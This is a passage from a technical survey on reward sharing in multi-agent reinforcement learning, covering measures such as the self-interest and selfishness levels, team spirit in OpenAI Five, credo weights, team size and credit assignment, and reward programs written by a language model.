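| Factoredness | One agent's reward and the team's reward for each change that agent could make alone | No; each agent has its own value | Small and large changes count equally; a value of 1 doesn't rule out a poor equilibrium |
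| Kosoy's score | A's payoffs and both agents' strategies | No | A rival that helps by mistake or under compulsion scores 1; undefined if B cannot affect A |
| Individual alignment | A principal's and its agent's utilities for all outcomes | Yes | Outcomes that never occur still count |
| Collective alignment | All agents' utilities on a comparable scale | Yes; one value for the group | An agent with very large stakes can hide opposition; a value near 1 doesn't rule out a poor equilibrium |
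| Group misalignment score | Each agent's goals and weights, and a conflict value for each pair of goals | Yes; one value for the group | The wording of goals can decide the result; averaging over areas can hide a serious conflict |

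## Measuring how much reward sharing a conflict requires

Correlation and factoredness describe the agents' objectives as they stand, but a designer can often change the rewards. The self-interest level is a single number that measures how much of each agent's reward must go to the others before cooperation is in every agent's interest. Researchers can compute it exactly from a small payoff table and estimate it for a Markov game by training agents.

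### Reward exchange and the self-interest level

Reward exchange is a form of reward sharing in which each agent keeps a share s of its own reward and splits the rest equally among the others. With n agents, agent i's reward after the exchange is

Rᵢ′ = sRᵢ + ((1 − s)/(n − 1)) Σⱼ≠ᵢ Rⱼ.

When s = 1, each agent keeps all of its own reward, and when s = 1/n, the n agents split everyone's reward equally, which makes it a team reward. The exchange only moves reward between agents, so the same behaviour produces the same total reward at every s. Other mixing rules, such as team spirit and credo, weight the rewards differently.

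Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, define the self-interest level s* as the largest share of its own reward that every agent can keep while cooperation remains dominant, meaning that it is the agent's best choice whatever the others do. If s* is near 1, the agents need to share very little. The lowest possible value for n agents is 1/n, which corresponds to a team reward split equally among them. A team reward always resolves a social dilemma as they define it, because every switch to cooperation raises the total reward.

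In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating costs the actor c and gives the other agent b. Under reward exchange, the actor bears only a share s of the cost and receives a share 1 − s of the benefit. Cooperating therefore changes its reward by −sc + (1 − s)b, whatever the other agent does. This is positive when

s < b/(b + c).

For b = 5 and c = 1, the threshold s* is 5/6. An agent that keeps 5/6 of its own reward and receives 1/6 of the other agent's gets 5/6 of 5 plus 1/6 of −1 by defecting against a cooperator. This is 4, the same as it would get by cooperating. If it keeps any less of its own reward, cooperating is strictly better. Raising b to 1,000 moves s* to 0.999, so the agents can resolve the conflict by giving away about a thousandth of their rewards. The reward correlation for that dilemma was close to 0, which doesn't show how little sharing is needed.

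In a linear public goods game, each of n agents starts with one unit and decides how much to put into a common fund. The fund multiplies all contributions by k, a number between 1 and n, and splits the result equally. Contributing one unit lowers the contributor's reward by 1 and raises every agent's reward, including the contributor's, by k/n. Under reward exchange, the contributor loses only s but still gains k/n, because the shares it receives of everyone's reward add up to 1. Contributing therefore increases its reward after the exchange when s is below k/n, so s* = k/n. If k = 2, agents can keep half of their rewards in a group of four but only a fifth in a group of ten.

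Cooperation may also be partial. Willis and colleagues consider a fund that multiplies the first part of each contribution by more than the rest. With ten agents and multipliers of 5 and 2, the agents contribute nothing if s, the share of its own reward each agent keeps, is above 0.5. They contribute the first part if s is between 0.2 and 0.5, and everything if s is below 0.2. The self-interest level is 0.2, but the agents already make the most valuable contributions when they share slightly more than half of their rewards.

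Some conflicts have no such threshold. The stag hunt above, where hare always yields 3, falls outside the definition because an agent that switches to stag alone lowers the total reward. Hare therefore remains the better reply to a partner hunting hare, even with a team reward. The agents' rewards are then identical, so more sharing can't solve the coordination problem that remains.

### The selfishness level

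Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, had already proposed a related measure. Each agent keeps its own reward and also receives a fraction α of the group's total. The selfishness level is the smallest α at which some outcome with the highest possible total is a Nash equilibrium without randomised choices.

In a game with one best outcome, the selfishness level is the largest ratio of an agent's gain to the group's loss, taken over every change a single agent could make from that outcome to increase its own reward. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that abandons mutual cooperation gains 1 and reduces the group's total reward by 4, so the level is 1/4. Adding a quarter of the total to each agent's reward gives it 5/4 of its own reward and 1/4 of the other's. These weights are in the same 5:1 proportion as under reward exchange with s = 5/6. In general, the two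 schemes create the same incentives when s = (1 + α)/(1 + nα).

Apt and Schäfer also convert between four formulas for altruism from earlier work. The altruism required in this dilemma is 1/4, 1/3, 1/5 or 1/6, depending on the formula, so a figure for altruism means little without its formula.

The selfishness level requires only that one good equilibrium exist, which is a weaker condition than the one the self-interest level uses. Suppose two hare hunters get 1 each instead of 3, while the other payoffs of the stag hunt stay the same. Hunting stag together is already an equilibrium with the highest total, so the selfishness level is 0. But against a partner that hunts hare, an agent that switches to stag gives up 1 and raises the partner's reward from 1 to 3. The switch benefits the agent only if it receives more than a third of the partner's 3, so the self-interest level is 2/3. The stricter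 condition is more useful for independent learners, because they may start in the bad equilibrium.

A good equilibrium can also require a lot of reward sharing when the agents' rewards look almost perfectly aligned. In the traveller's dilemma, the payoffs have a correlation of 0.99, but the selfishness level is 1/2, which means that each player would have to give the other a quarter of their reward before both naming 100 became an equilibrium.

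The two measures can also suggest opposite trends as a group grows. The table below compares the public goods game for k = 2 with a prisoner's dilemma in which each cooperator loses 1 and gives 5 to every other agent.

| Agents | Dilemma: self-interest level | Dilemma: selfishness level | Public goods: self-interest level | Public goods: selfishness level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.83 | 0.07 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
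| 10 | 0.83 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 0.83 | 0.002 | 0.02 | 0.98 |

As the group grows, the selfishness level in the dilemma falls towards zero because each cooperator helps more agents, while the self-interest level stays the same. In the public goods game, the self-interest level falls towards zero mainly because splitting rewards equally among more agents leaves each with a smaller share. The weight an agent must place on another agent's reward relative to its own, (1 − s)/((n − 1)s), rises only from 1/3 to about 1/2. This ratio is better for comparing groups of different sizes.

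Apt and Schäfer also found games with an infinite selfishness level. One is a tragedy of the commons in which each agent chooses what fraction of a resource to take, and each unit is worth less as the total taken rises. Two agents maximize their combined payoff by taking 0.25 each. An agent that takes 0.26 instead gains 0.0024, while the group loses only 0.0001. The gain is 24 times the loss, and this ratio grows without limit as the excess shrinks, so no finite α removes the incentive to take more than 0.25.

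In terms of reward exchange, an infinite level means only a full team reward gives the exact optimum. Yet if each of the two agents keeps 60% of its own reward, they reach an equilibrium with 99% of the highest total. An experiment that couldn't detect a 1% loss would therefore give a self-interest level of 0.6 or higher, although the exact value is 0.5.

### Unequal transfers

Equal splitting is wasteful when each agent's reward depends on only some of the others. In a three-agent example from Willis and colleagues, each agent can defect and earn 1, or cooperate and give 3 to the next agent in a circle. Under reward exchange, a cooperator gives up the s it would have kept by defecting and gets back (1 − s)/2 of the 3, so s* is 3/5. Half of what each agent gives away goes to an agent whose choice doesn't affect the giver's reward.

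If each agent instead shares reward only with the one agent that can help it, giving away a quarter is enough. Cooperating then costs an agent 3/4 of 1 and returns 1/4 of 3, so it breaks even. The 3/4 that each agent keeps is the general self-interest level, which is the largest share that every agent can keep at least, under some set of transfers that makes cooperation dominant. In a variant where each cooperator gives 1.5 to each of the other two agents, the general level stays at 3/5, because every agent has to encourage both of the others to cooperate.

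The difference grows with the size of the circle. With 100 agents, each can keep only about 3% of its reward under equal exchange, but 75% under targeted transfers. A designer whose robots interact mainly with their neighbours can therefore preserve much stronger individual incentives by having them share rewards locally.

Given a payoff table, a linear program can find the best transfers, but the number of constraints grows exponentially with the number of agents. On a laptop, the calculation took 86 seconds for 17 agents, and each further agent roughly tripled the time.

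The result guarantees the highest total but not a fair division. Suppose mutual cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma earns one agent 9 and the other 3, because the first agent's payoffs are three times as large. The best transfers have each agent keep half of its reward, which leaves both with 6. Independent parties would also need a currency that they all value equally and a way to enforce the promise to share rewards. A simulator needs neither, because the designer can set the rewards.

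### Estimating the level in a Markov game

No single action in a Markov game counts as cooperating, so the threshold can't be calculated from a payoff table. Willis and colleagues (2025) therefore treated a group as fully cooperative if its total reward was as high as that of agents trained with a team reward. Their method estimates the largest s at which independent learners reach that standard.

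1. Train one agent alone, then add others one at a time until the group is complete. Each agent learns its own policy and keeps its whole reward. This gives the agents time to learn how the environment works before they have to deal with many others.
2. Introduce reward exchange and lower s in stages, continuing from the policies of the stage before. For seven agents, the nine values ran from 0.77 down to 0.14, which is a team reward. Each stage lasted 9,000 episodes.
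3. Repeat the whole process with different random seeds, and record the group's mean total reward at the end of each stage. Willis and colleagues used five seeds.
4. Take the stage with the highest mean as the reference, and use Dunnett's test, which compares several groups with one reference group, to find the stages that are significantly worse. The estimate is the largest s that is not significantly worse than the best.

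The test is deliberately hard because the agents start with selfish policies. If agents that have learned to overharvest change their behaviour once s is low enough, the selfish equilibrium has probably stopped being stable. Agents that started out cooperating might have kept cooperating even if that equilibrium were still stable.

The results near the threshold were as follows, with standard deviations across seeds in brackets.

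| Share kept, s | Commons Harvest: total reward | p-value | Clean Up: total reward | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 295 (171) | 0.01 | 3,646 (416) | 0.00 |
| 0.29 | 540 (45) | best | 4,173 (374) | 0.06 |
| 0.25 | 510 (48) | 0.17 | 4,613 (439) | best |
| 0.22 | 524 (30) | 0.27 | 4,289 (674) | 0.20 |

Willis and colleagues put s* between 0.29 and 0.33 for Commons Harvest and between 0.25 and 0.29 for Clean Up, with seven agents in each. The agents had to give away around 70% of their rewards but didn't need a full team reward. At s = 0.25, an agent gets half as much reward from an apple another agent picks as from one it picks itself.

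The evidence that the two environments differ is weak. Willis and colleagues counted a stage as worse if its p-value was below 0.1. With the more common cutoff of 0.05, 0.29 would have passed in Clean Up too, giving both environments the same estimate. Noisy data also bias the estimates upward because they make a real drop in performance harder to detect, which could easily happen with only five seeds.

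In recordings of Clean Up made before reward exchange, three agents cleaned the river at the start of an episode, left to pick apples when they appeared, and returned to cleaning only when the apples stopped growing. After reward exchange, one of the three cleaned full time and picked no apples, because its share of the others' rewards made cleaning worthwhile.

### Checking for a dilemma with Schelling diagrams

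A low group reward doesn't prove that the agents' interests conflict, since they may have learned badly. A Schelling diagram, named after the economist Thomas Schelling, helps to distinguish these cases. It plots the rewards for cooperating and defecting against the number of other agents that cooperate. The motive for defecting is fear if defecting gives a higher reward than cooperating when few others cooperate, and greed if it does so when many cooperate. Hughes and colleagues drew such diagrams for the original Clean Up and Harvest.

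To draw a diagram for a Markov game, researchers need one set of policies to represent cooperation and another to represent defection. Willis and colleagues took their cooperators from groups trained at s* and their defectors from groups trained without sharing, then ran 225 episodes with each mix of the two. In Commons Harvest, an agent always did better by defecting, but each additional cooperator raised the group's total. Clean Up also met their definition of a social dilemma. The group's total in that game jumped when a second cooperator joined, because one agent couldn't clean the river faster than it filled with waste.

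The third environment, Externality Mushrooms, failed the test. Five agents eat mushrooms of several colours. A red mushroom gives a reward of 1 to the agent that eats it, a green one gives 2 split among all five, and a blue one gives 3 split among the other four. Reward exchange slightly lowered the group's total, even though these rewards appear to set private gains against shared ones. In the diagram, the total was highest when one agent defected, which the definition rules out.

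The reason is that eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow. An agent that eats green mushrooms soon benefits from the green ones that others eat, so even a selfish agent gains by eating them. Agents that began training in a full group never discovered this delayed benefit and ate red mushrooms almost exclusively. Agents that began training alone discovered it because a green mushroom is worth more to each agent when fewer share it. A designer who saw only the agents that began in a full group would have wrongly blamed their poor result on conflicting goals.

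The diagrams depend on the policies used to produce them. In *SocialJax*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025), including Willis, rebuilt several of these environments to run much faster and took their cooperators from groups trained with a team reward. In their open version of Commons Harvest, an agent did better by cooperating if all the others cooperated, whereas Willis and colleagues had earlier found that an agent always did better by defecting.

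*Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (2024) uses the same kind of diagram to check four environments, including a version of Clean Up. The policies don't have to come from reinforcement learning. For the diagrams in *OpenSocialJax*, the researchers prompted agents run by the language model GPT-6-Luna to care either about the whole group or only about their own score. Both environments tested this way met the conditions for a social dilemma, even though the self-interested agents were free to clean the river.

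### How far the estimate depends on training

Willis and colleagues checked their estimates by training new groups from the single-agent policies, each at a fixed s. Groups trained at s* or with a team reward learned to cooperate, while agents that shared no reward didn't. The groups at s* earned the most in both environments. Willis and colleagues suggest that keeping more individual reward made credit assignment easier and lazy agents less likely. Beyond s*, groups with more closely aligned goals performed worse.

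Groups that kept slightly more than the estimated s* also learned to cooperate, though more slowly, so cooperation can emerge at a higher s than the estimate. The estimate indicates how much sharing agents trained with this algorithm needed to abandon selfish habits. Agents without such habits needed less.

The staged method also mixes the effect of sharing with that of training time. By the end of the stage at s = 0.29, the agents had trained for 9,000 more episodes than by the end of the stage at 0.33. Some of the improvement could have come from this extra training, especially since the groups above s* in the check needed longer to succeed. Training a comparison group at 0.33 for another 9,000 episodes would separate the two effects.

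Guo and colleagues reran reward exchange in their rebuilt environments without adding agents gradually or lowering s in stages. They varied the weight on another agent's reward relative to an agent's own, from 0 (no sharing) to 1 (a team reward). The table gives the mean returns.

| Environment | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coins, 2 agents | 39 | 93 | 162 | 163 | 164 |
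| Clean Up, 7 agents | 0 | 1,260 | 1,780 | 1,310 | 970 |
| Commons Harvest (open), 7 agents | 67 | 70 | 283 | 393 | 420 |
| Mushrooms, 5 agents | 232 | 342 | 415 | 410 | 398 |

The result in Coins fits the simple formula. An agent that takes a coin of the other agent's colour gains 1, and the other agent loses 2. An agent that leaves the coin therefore gives up c = 1 and benefits the other by b = 2, or b = 3 if the other then collects it, so the threshold for s should lie between 2/3 and 3/4. Returns were poor at s = 0.8, which corresponds to a ratio of 0.25, and close to the maximum at s = 2/3.

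Clean Up again did best at s = 0.25, the value for a ratio of 0.5 with seven agents, and its return was nearly twice that of a team reward. In Commons Harvest, the same s gave only two-thirds of the best return. Guo and colleagues chose the least sharing that reached 95% of the best return, and in Commons Harvest this was a full team reward, or s = 0.14. The earlier estimate of s was about twice as high. A ratio of 0.75 only narrowly missed the 95% mark, with a return of 393 (standard deviation 21) against 420 (standard deviation 35) for the team reward. Had they used a significance test instead, they might well have accepted the 0.75 ratio.

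Sharing also raised returns in Mushrooms, where Willis and colleagues had found no benefit. Agents that start training in a full group tend to miss the delayed value of green mushrooms, and sharing the others' rewards could make up for that. But the rebuilt environments also differ from the originals in maps, episode lengths and some growth rules, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference in results is due to training.

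The standard for full cooperation also depends on the learning algorithm. In Commons Harvest, one agent alone earned more than all seven together, even after reward exchange had restored cooperation. With a team reward, all seven would have been better off if one had followed the single-agent policy while the other six waited in an empty corner. The team reward left them with no conflict of interest, so the remaining loss came from poor coordination. A better algorithm could raise or lower s*. It might reach today's standard with less sharing, or it might achieve so much more with a team reward that a group keeping 29% would no longer count as fully cooperative.

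## Choosing how much reward agents share

A designer can reward each agent for its own results, those of a small subgroup, those of the whole group, or a mix of these. Rewarding agents for the whole group's results exactly matches the aim of maximizing total reward, but in several experiments groups earned more when agents put extra weight on their own rewards or shared only within a small team. This seems to be mostly because of how agents learn, which affects both how much they should share and when.

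### Team spirit in OpenAI Five

OpenAI Five controlled a team of five characters, called heroes, in the video game Dota 2, and it beat the world champions in 2019. During training, each hero i earned a raw reward ρᵢ for events such as gaining gold or losing health. OpenAI then mixed the rewards with a setting called team spirit, τ:

rᵢ = (1 − τ)ρᵢ + τρ̄,

where ρ̄ is the average raw reward of the five heroes. At τ = 0, each hero receives only its own reward, and at τ = 1, all five receive the average. The heroes had a common interest even at τ = 0, because events such as winning the game or destroying an enemy tower paid every hero on the team.

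Team spirit is reward exchange with a different parameter. With n agents and team spirit τ, each agent keeps a share s = 1 − τ + τ/n of its own reward. *Balancing Rational and Other-Regarding Preferences in Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (2021) uses the name Cooperative Reward Shaping for the same idea of training on a mixture of selfish and social rewards, and describes it as the simplest way to balance the two.

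OpenAI wanted the heroes to maximise the team's success, which corresponds to a team spirit of τ = 1, but began training at 0.3 and raised the value to 1 later. It started low to reduce the variance of the gradient, which is the learning algorithm's estimate, from sampled games, of how to adjust its network. This estimate is noisier when a hero's reward depends on what its teammates happened to do. Lower team spirit gave each hero clearer feedback while it was still learning basic skills such as fighting.

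Suppose the heroes' raw rewards vary independently and by the same amount. At τ = 0.3, a hero receives 0.76 of its own reward and 0.06 of each teammate's, so the standard deviation from its teammates' rewards combined is about 0.16 times that from its own. At τ = 1, the standard deviation from its teammates' rewards is twice that from its own.

OpenAI tested fixed values of τ in smaller training runs. It measured skill on a scale where random play scores 0, a simple scripted program about 105, and the version that beat the champions 254. The heroes learned fastest with τ = 0 up to a score of about 125, and with τ = 0.5 at scores of 150 and 175. OpenAI expected τ = 1 to be best later in training, but these runs stopped too early to show it.

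When OpenAI trained the system again from scratch, it raised τ from 0.3 to 0.8 after 13 days, phasing in the change over a day or two. The new version matched the original's skill before the planned increase to 1. Champion-level play therefore didn't require full sharing, though 0.8 may not be as good as 1 in general, since other settings also differed between the two runs.

### Credo: weights on self, subgroup and whole group

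Team spirit treats all teammates alike. *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning* (Radke, Larson and Brecht, 2023) adds subgroups as a level between the individual and the whole group. An agent's credo is three weights that add up to 1: ψ on its own reward, φ on the average reward of its subgroup, and ω on the average reward of everyone. The agent learns from the weighted sum. When φ = 0, ω is the same as team spirit.

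The first experiment used a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating gives the partner a reward of b = 5 and reduces the actor's own reward by c, which was 1, 2 or 3. Twenty-five agents in five teams played single rounds with randomly drawn partners. Agents knew their partner's team but not which agent it was. The chance ν of meeting a teammate was 0.06, 0.2 or 0.5. Combining the three values of c with the three values of ν gave nine settings, and Radke and colleagues trained agents with 21 different credos in each.

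They first calculated when a fully team-focused agent (φ = 1) gains by cooperating. Cooperating with a teammate raises the pair's average reward by (b − c)/2, while cooperating with an outsider costs c. The agent therefore gains on average when ν(b − c)/2 ≥ (1 − ν)c, which simplifies to

ν ≥ 2c/(b + c).

The threshold is 1/3 for c = 1, 4/7 for c = 2 and 3/4 for c = 3. Only the setting with c = 1 and ν = 0.5 reaches it, so by this calculation the agents had an incentive to defect in eight of the nine settings. Yet fully team-focused agents learned to cooperate in five. In the setting with c = 1 and ν = 0.2, almost all of them cooperated even with agents outside their team, with whom they shared no reward. Fully self-focused agents defected at once, and when all 25 agents shared a team reward, they cooperated with everyone.

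The count of eight settings depends on two simplifications. The formula assumes that one agent bears the full cost of helping an outsider, but in training the team of five split every cost and benefit. With costs and benefits shared this way, the threshold is c/b, and the agents have an incentive to defect in only six settings, with a tie in a seventh. The formula also assumes that an agent doesn't know whether its partner is a teammate. The agents could see this, so in all nine settings their best choice in a single round was to cooperate with teammates and defect against outsiders.

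Their cooperation with outsiders therefore still needs explaining. Radke and colleagues suggest that sharing made rewards less variable and that play with teammates gave strong positive feedback for cooperating. The agents may also have failed to learn that defecting increased their reward. Defecting against an outsider saves the team c, but the agent receives only a fifth of that, and its teammates' results obscure the gain. Two results fit this explanation. Cooperation fell when c rose to 3, which makes the gain easier to detect. In an earlier study, *Exploring the Benefits of Teams in Multiagent Learning* (2022), the same researchers divided 30 agents into five teams of six with c = 1. The agents cooperated with outsiders when b was 5 but defected against them when b was 2, and the lower b makes the other rewards less noisy. If this explanation is right, agents that learned better would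 cooperate less with outsiders.

### Who cleans and who picks

In the second experiment, six agents played Clean Up in three teams of two, and Radke and colleagues ran each of the 21 credos eight times. The table shows four of the credos. The correlation column gives the average correlation between pairs of agents' rewards after sharing, assuming that their raw rewards are independent and have equal variance.

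| Weights on self, team, whole group | Value of an apple picked by oneself / a teammate / another agent | Average reward correlation | Mean reward per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1 | 0.17 / 0.17 / 0.17 | 1.00 | 230.3 |
| 0.2, 0, 0.8 | 0.33 / 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.80 | 305.5 |
| 0.2, 0.8, 0 | 0.60 / 0.40 / 0 | 0.18 | 299.4 |
| 0.4, 0.6, 0 | 0.70 / 0.30 / 0 | 0.14 | 249.8 |

Agents that put a weight of 0.2 on their own reward and 0.8 on the whole group's earned a mean reward 33% higher than agents given a full team reward. Agents that shared reward with only one partner did almost as well, although they put no weight on the other four agents. Group performance therefore didn't consistently rise with goal alignment here. Fully self-focused agents still did worst, so some sharing was necessary.

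With a full team reward, four agents typically cleaned and two picked, although two cleaners were enough to keep apples growing. A cleaner received a sixth of the reward for every apple, no matter who picked it, so it had little reason to start picking. When each agent put a weight of 0.2 on its own reward, an apple was worth 2.5 times as much to the agent that picked it as to any other agent. Four agents then picked, and the two cleaners still received enough reward from those apples to keep cleaning.

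When the agents shared reward mainly within pairs, two of the pairs usually split into one cleaner and one picker, while both members of the third pair picked. When each agent put a weight of 0.4 on its own reward and 0.6 on its team's, only one pair divided the work reliably. The group then had fewer than two full-time cleaners, and fewer apples grew.

Radke and colleagues illustrate these roles with one representative run per setting, and the apple counts from those runs differ from the means in the table. With a team reward, the two pickers collected just over 700 apples each, or about 233 per agent when averaged over all agents, which is close to the mean of 230.3. In the best setting, four pickers collected about 600 each, or about 400 per agent. This is well above the mean of 305.5, so other runs must have yielded fewer apples.

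Choosing the best of 21 averages also tends to exaggerate its advantage. But four of the five best credos put most of their weight on the team, which would be unlikely if the differences were only noise. In the earlier 2022 study, two teams of three and three teams of two both earned more in Clean Up than one team of six. Rewards were less equal among the three pairs than between the two teams of three, because one pair picked apples and did no cleaning.

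The best credo with no team weight corresponds to each agent keeping s = 1/3 of its own reward. Willis and colleagues put the self-interest level for Clean Up with seven agents between 0.25 and 0.29. These results are compatible because the credo experiment tested no value of s between 1/6 and 1/3.

### Why more sharing can hurt

As more agents share their rewards, each agent's own action accounts for less of the reward it receives. If n agents receive a team reward and their raw rewards vary independently and equally, the combined raw reward of the other agents has a standard deviation √(n − 1) times that of an agent's own. The agent therefore needs about n times as much experience to judge its own effect as precisely as it could without sharing. Multiplying the team reward by n doesn't help, because it also multiplies the noise by n.

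Some sharing can still make learning easier. *Towards a Better Understanding of Learning with Multiagent Teams* (Radke, Larson and colleagues, 2023) describes an environment with two states. Visiting the first turns on a switch but gives no reward. Visiting the second gives a reward of r if the switch is on, and then turns it off. An agent on its own gets no immediate reward for turning on the switch. An agent with n − 1 teammates can receive at least r/n at that moment, as its share of the reward a teammate is collecting in the second state.

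Their first theorem generalises this. Suppose each teammate is outside the rewarding state with probability ζ. In a team of n agents, the chance that at least one teammate is in that state is 1 − ζⁿ⁻¹, which rises towards 1 as the team grows. For ζ = 1/2, it is 50% with one teammate and 94% with four. An agent in a larger team is therefore more likely to get some reward while doing useful work that is not itself rewarded.

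But the reward also has to depend on that work. Suppose agents move at random among four states, only one of which has the switch. With one teammate, the chance that nobody else is at the switch is 75%, so an agent's own visit usually matters. With three teammates the chance is 42%, and with fifteen it is about 1%. An agent in a large team would therefore receive nearly all of the same rewards without visiting the switch itself.

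To describe this loss of information, Radke and colleagues extend a definition from single-agent learning. Let Z be the return an agent receives after taking action a in state s. The information that the action carries is

I(s, a) = D_KL(p(Z | s, a) ‖ p(Z | s)),

where D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how different two probability distributions are. It is 0 if knowing the action doesn't change the distribution of returns. A game is (ε, μ)-information-sparse if, under the policies with which agents start training, either the average of I(s, a) is at most ε or its variance is at most μ. Too little information, or information that is too evenly spread over states and actions, then counts as making credit assignment infeasible.

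The variance condition is questionable. Suppose an agent chooses with equal probability between an action with a reward of 1 and another with a reward of 0. Both actions carry one bit of information, so the variance is 0 and the game counts as information-sparse, although almost any learner would solve it.

According to the second theorem, the information in the team reward falls to zero as the team grows, so a large enough team makes any game information-sparse. Radke and colleagues conclude that the best team is the largest one that stays above both thresholds, but they have no method for calculating ε or μ for a given task. Their proof has gaps. It relies on the variance of the team reward shrinking as the team grows, which would not happen if the reward were a sum instead of an average. It also gives the variance of the average as σ²/√n instead of σ²/n, and it treats the entropy of a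 normal distribution as if it stopped at 0, when it falls without limit as the variance shrinks.

If the rewards of a team's n members are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, the team reward carries ½ log₂(n/(n − 1)) bits of information about any one member's reward, whether the team reward is a sum or an average. This falls from 0.5 bits for two agents to 0.13 for six and 0.02 for thirty.

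### Experiments on team size

Radke and colleagues tested the theory in four environments. The simplest added two useless states to the two-state example and made one move in ten go wrong. Agents also explored at random, so about a third of their moves were unintended. A single agent earned 25.2% of the best possible reward, while a team of two earned 66.5% of the best possible for its size. Returns diminished in larger teams, whose agents visited the switch too often and the rewarding state too rarely.

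In Clean Up, teams of two and four earned the highest average reward per agent, and rewards tended to fall in teams larger than four. In a team of four, the two cleaners took different halves of the river. In a team of six, three agents cleaned, but two of them covered the same stretch.

In Neural MMO, a large simulated world, agents had to gather both food and water and were rewarded only when the lower of the two supplies rose. A single agent learned nothing useful, teams of two to four did best, and members of larger teams got in one another's way.

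The last two environments don't isolate credit assignment. Adding agents to the same map also increases competition for the same apples or lakes, so the average reward can fall even if every agent learns perfectly. The credo experiments are better evidence because they kept the number of agents at six and changed only how the agents shared rewards.

In the fourth environment, the prisoner's dilemma, agents with just one teammate learned to cooperate widely, even though they met that teammate in only 3% of rounds. In teams of 30, the average reward fell to about 2, which is what agents earn by choosing at random when b = 5 and c = 1. But in the 2022 study, a single team of 30 earned about as much as the smaller teams that learned to cooperate, so team size alone doesn't explain the failure, and details of the training must also matter.

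### Individual preferences in a cooperative group

Agents that share a task can prefer different ways of doing it. In *Balancing Individual Preferences and Shared Objectives in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Durugkar, Liebman and Stone (2020) mixed each agent's preference linearly with the task reward. They proved that the agents can reach an equilibrium with the highest task reward even if their preferences are not fully aligned with the task.

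In the pure coordination game, for example, two agents earn 10 each if they choose the same action. Suppose agent 1 also gets a preference reward of 10 for choosing A, and agent 2 gets the same for choosing B. Let w be the weight on the preference reward and 1 − w the weight on the task reward. If both choose A, agent 2 receives 10(1 − w), while switching to B would give it 10w. It has no reason to switch as long as w is at most 1/2, so both choosing A remains an equilibrium.

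The agents still have to find that equilibrium. If both prefer A, even a small weight makes A the better choice against a partner who chooses at random, so their shared preference serves as a convention that the game itself doesn't provide. If they prefer different actions, the same small weight pushes them toward different choices at the start of training.

*Learning Coordinated Preference for Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives another example. Two agents each choose a number, and the team does best if the numbers are a certain distance apart and centred on zero. Each agent also learns from two guiding objectives, one favouring +1 and the other −1. If both agents must use the same weights as each other for these objectives, the best possible team return is −25/16. With suitable weights for each agent, the return rises to −3/2. If the agents swap those weights,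 it falls to −7/4, even though the weights are just as diverse.

The credo experiments gave all six agents the same weights, so nothing in the rewards indicated who should clean. Giving agents different weights could help, but the designer would have to know in advance which agent suits which role, or let the agents learn the weights.

### Learning the weights during training

In *Learning to Learn Group Alignment*, Radke and Tilbury (2023) gave each agent a second policy, alongside the one that plays the game, to adjust its credo, the three weights it places on itself, its team and the whole group. After every 96 episodes, the second policy can change the weights in steps of 0.2 or leave them unchanged, and it learns from the reward that follows. Each agent contributes part of its reward to a team pool and a whole-group pool, and receives a share of each pool in proportion to its weight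 on that group.

Radke and Tilbury tested six self-tuning agents in Clean Up, grouped in three pairs and starting from a full team reward. After 320 million steps, the self-tuning agents had a mean reward of 320, compared with 264 for agents that kept sharing everything. Agents with a fixed credo of full team focus did slightly better than the self-tuning agents. Radke and Tilbury did only four runs of each kind and call these results preliminary.

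In one run, three agents cleaned and three picked until one cleaner switched to picking in the second half of training. The group then had the same division of work as the best groups in the earlier experiment. The agents also ended up with different credos. In one pair, the cleaner kept more weight on the whole group and the picker slightly more on itself.

Those choices match the agents' incentives. A cleaner earns no apples, so it contributes nothing to the funds and gains by drawing more from them. A picker gains by keeping its apples. If every picker did so, the funds would be empty and no agent would have a reason to clean. This didn't happen before the experiment ended, but the method doesn't rule it out, because each agent tunes its weights for its own benefit.

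D3C (Gemp et al., 2022) also adjusts reward sharing during training. It is designed to reduce the price of anarchy, the group's loss when each agent pursues its own reward instead of the best joint outcome. According to Radke and Tilbury, D3C randomly perturbs the sharing weights and doesn't use predefined teams.

*Preference-Guided Cooperation in Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) removes the conflict over the weights by judging them against the team's goal. The designer fixes how the team should trade off several objectives, and each agent has its own adjustable weights on those objectives. The algorithm, MIRL, estimates how a small change in an agent's weights would alter its learning and thereby the team's result, then adjusts the weights to improve that result.

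### Reward programs written by a language model

A designer can also leave the team reward as it is and add shaping rewards for each agent. *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* has a language model write these as short programs. At each step, agent i learns from

r̃ᵢ = r + λpᵢ,

where r is the shared task reward, pᵢ is the program's output for that agent and λ is a fixed scale.

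1. The language model reads a description of the task and writes four candidate programs. Automatic checks reject programs that fail to run or could produce unbounded rewards, and the model gets a limited number of attempts to repair them.
2. Each valid program is used to train a new pair of agents for 21 iterations.
3. The system ranks the programs by the task reward alone, so a program can't win by paying out large shaping rewards.
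4. The language model receives the scores, along with measures of how the agents' actions and shaping rewards were related, and writes four more programs.

The researchers tested the method in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks earn 20 points for each soup they deliver within 200 steps. The table shows the average task reward in four kitchens.

| Kitchen | Task reward only | Best program, round 1 | Best program, round 2 |
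|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 148 | 180 | 188 |
| Forced Coordination | 32 | 55 | 103 |
| Coordination Ring | 13 | 102 | 153 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 231 | 322 | 381 |

The gains were largest where the cooks had to pass ingredients to each other or avoid blocking a circular corridor. In Coordination Ring, the return rose nearly twelvefold from a baseline of 13. The paper also reports that deliveries per episode rose from 0.15 to 7.65, a 51-fold increase. At 20 points each, 0.15 deliveries would earn only 3 points, so one of the two baseline figures must be wrong. By either figure, agents trained on the task reward alone barely learned to deliver soup.

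The comparison somewhat favours the generated programs, because each is the best of several candidates while the baseline is a single setting. The reported spread is across evaluation episodes, not repeated training runs. The baseline also had no intermediate rewards, so the results show that adding them helps, but not that a language model designs them better than a person would.

### Is the loss due to alignment or to weak learning?

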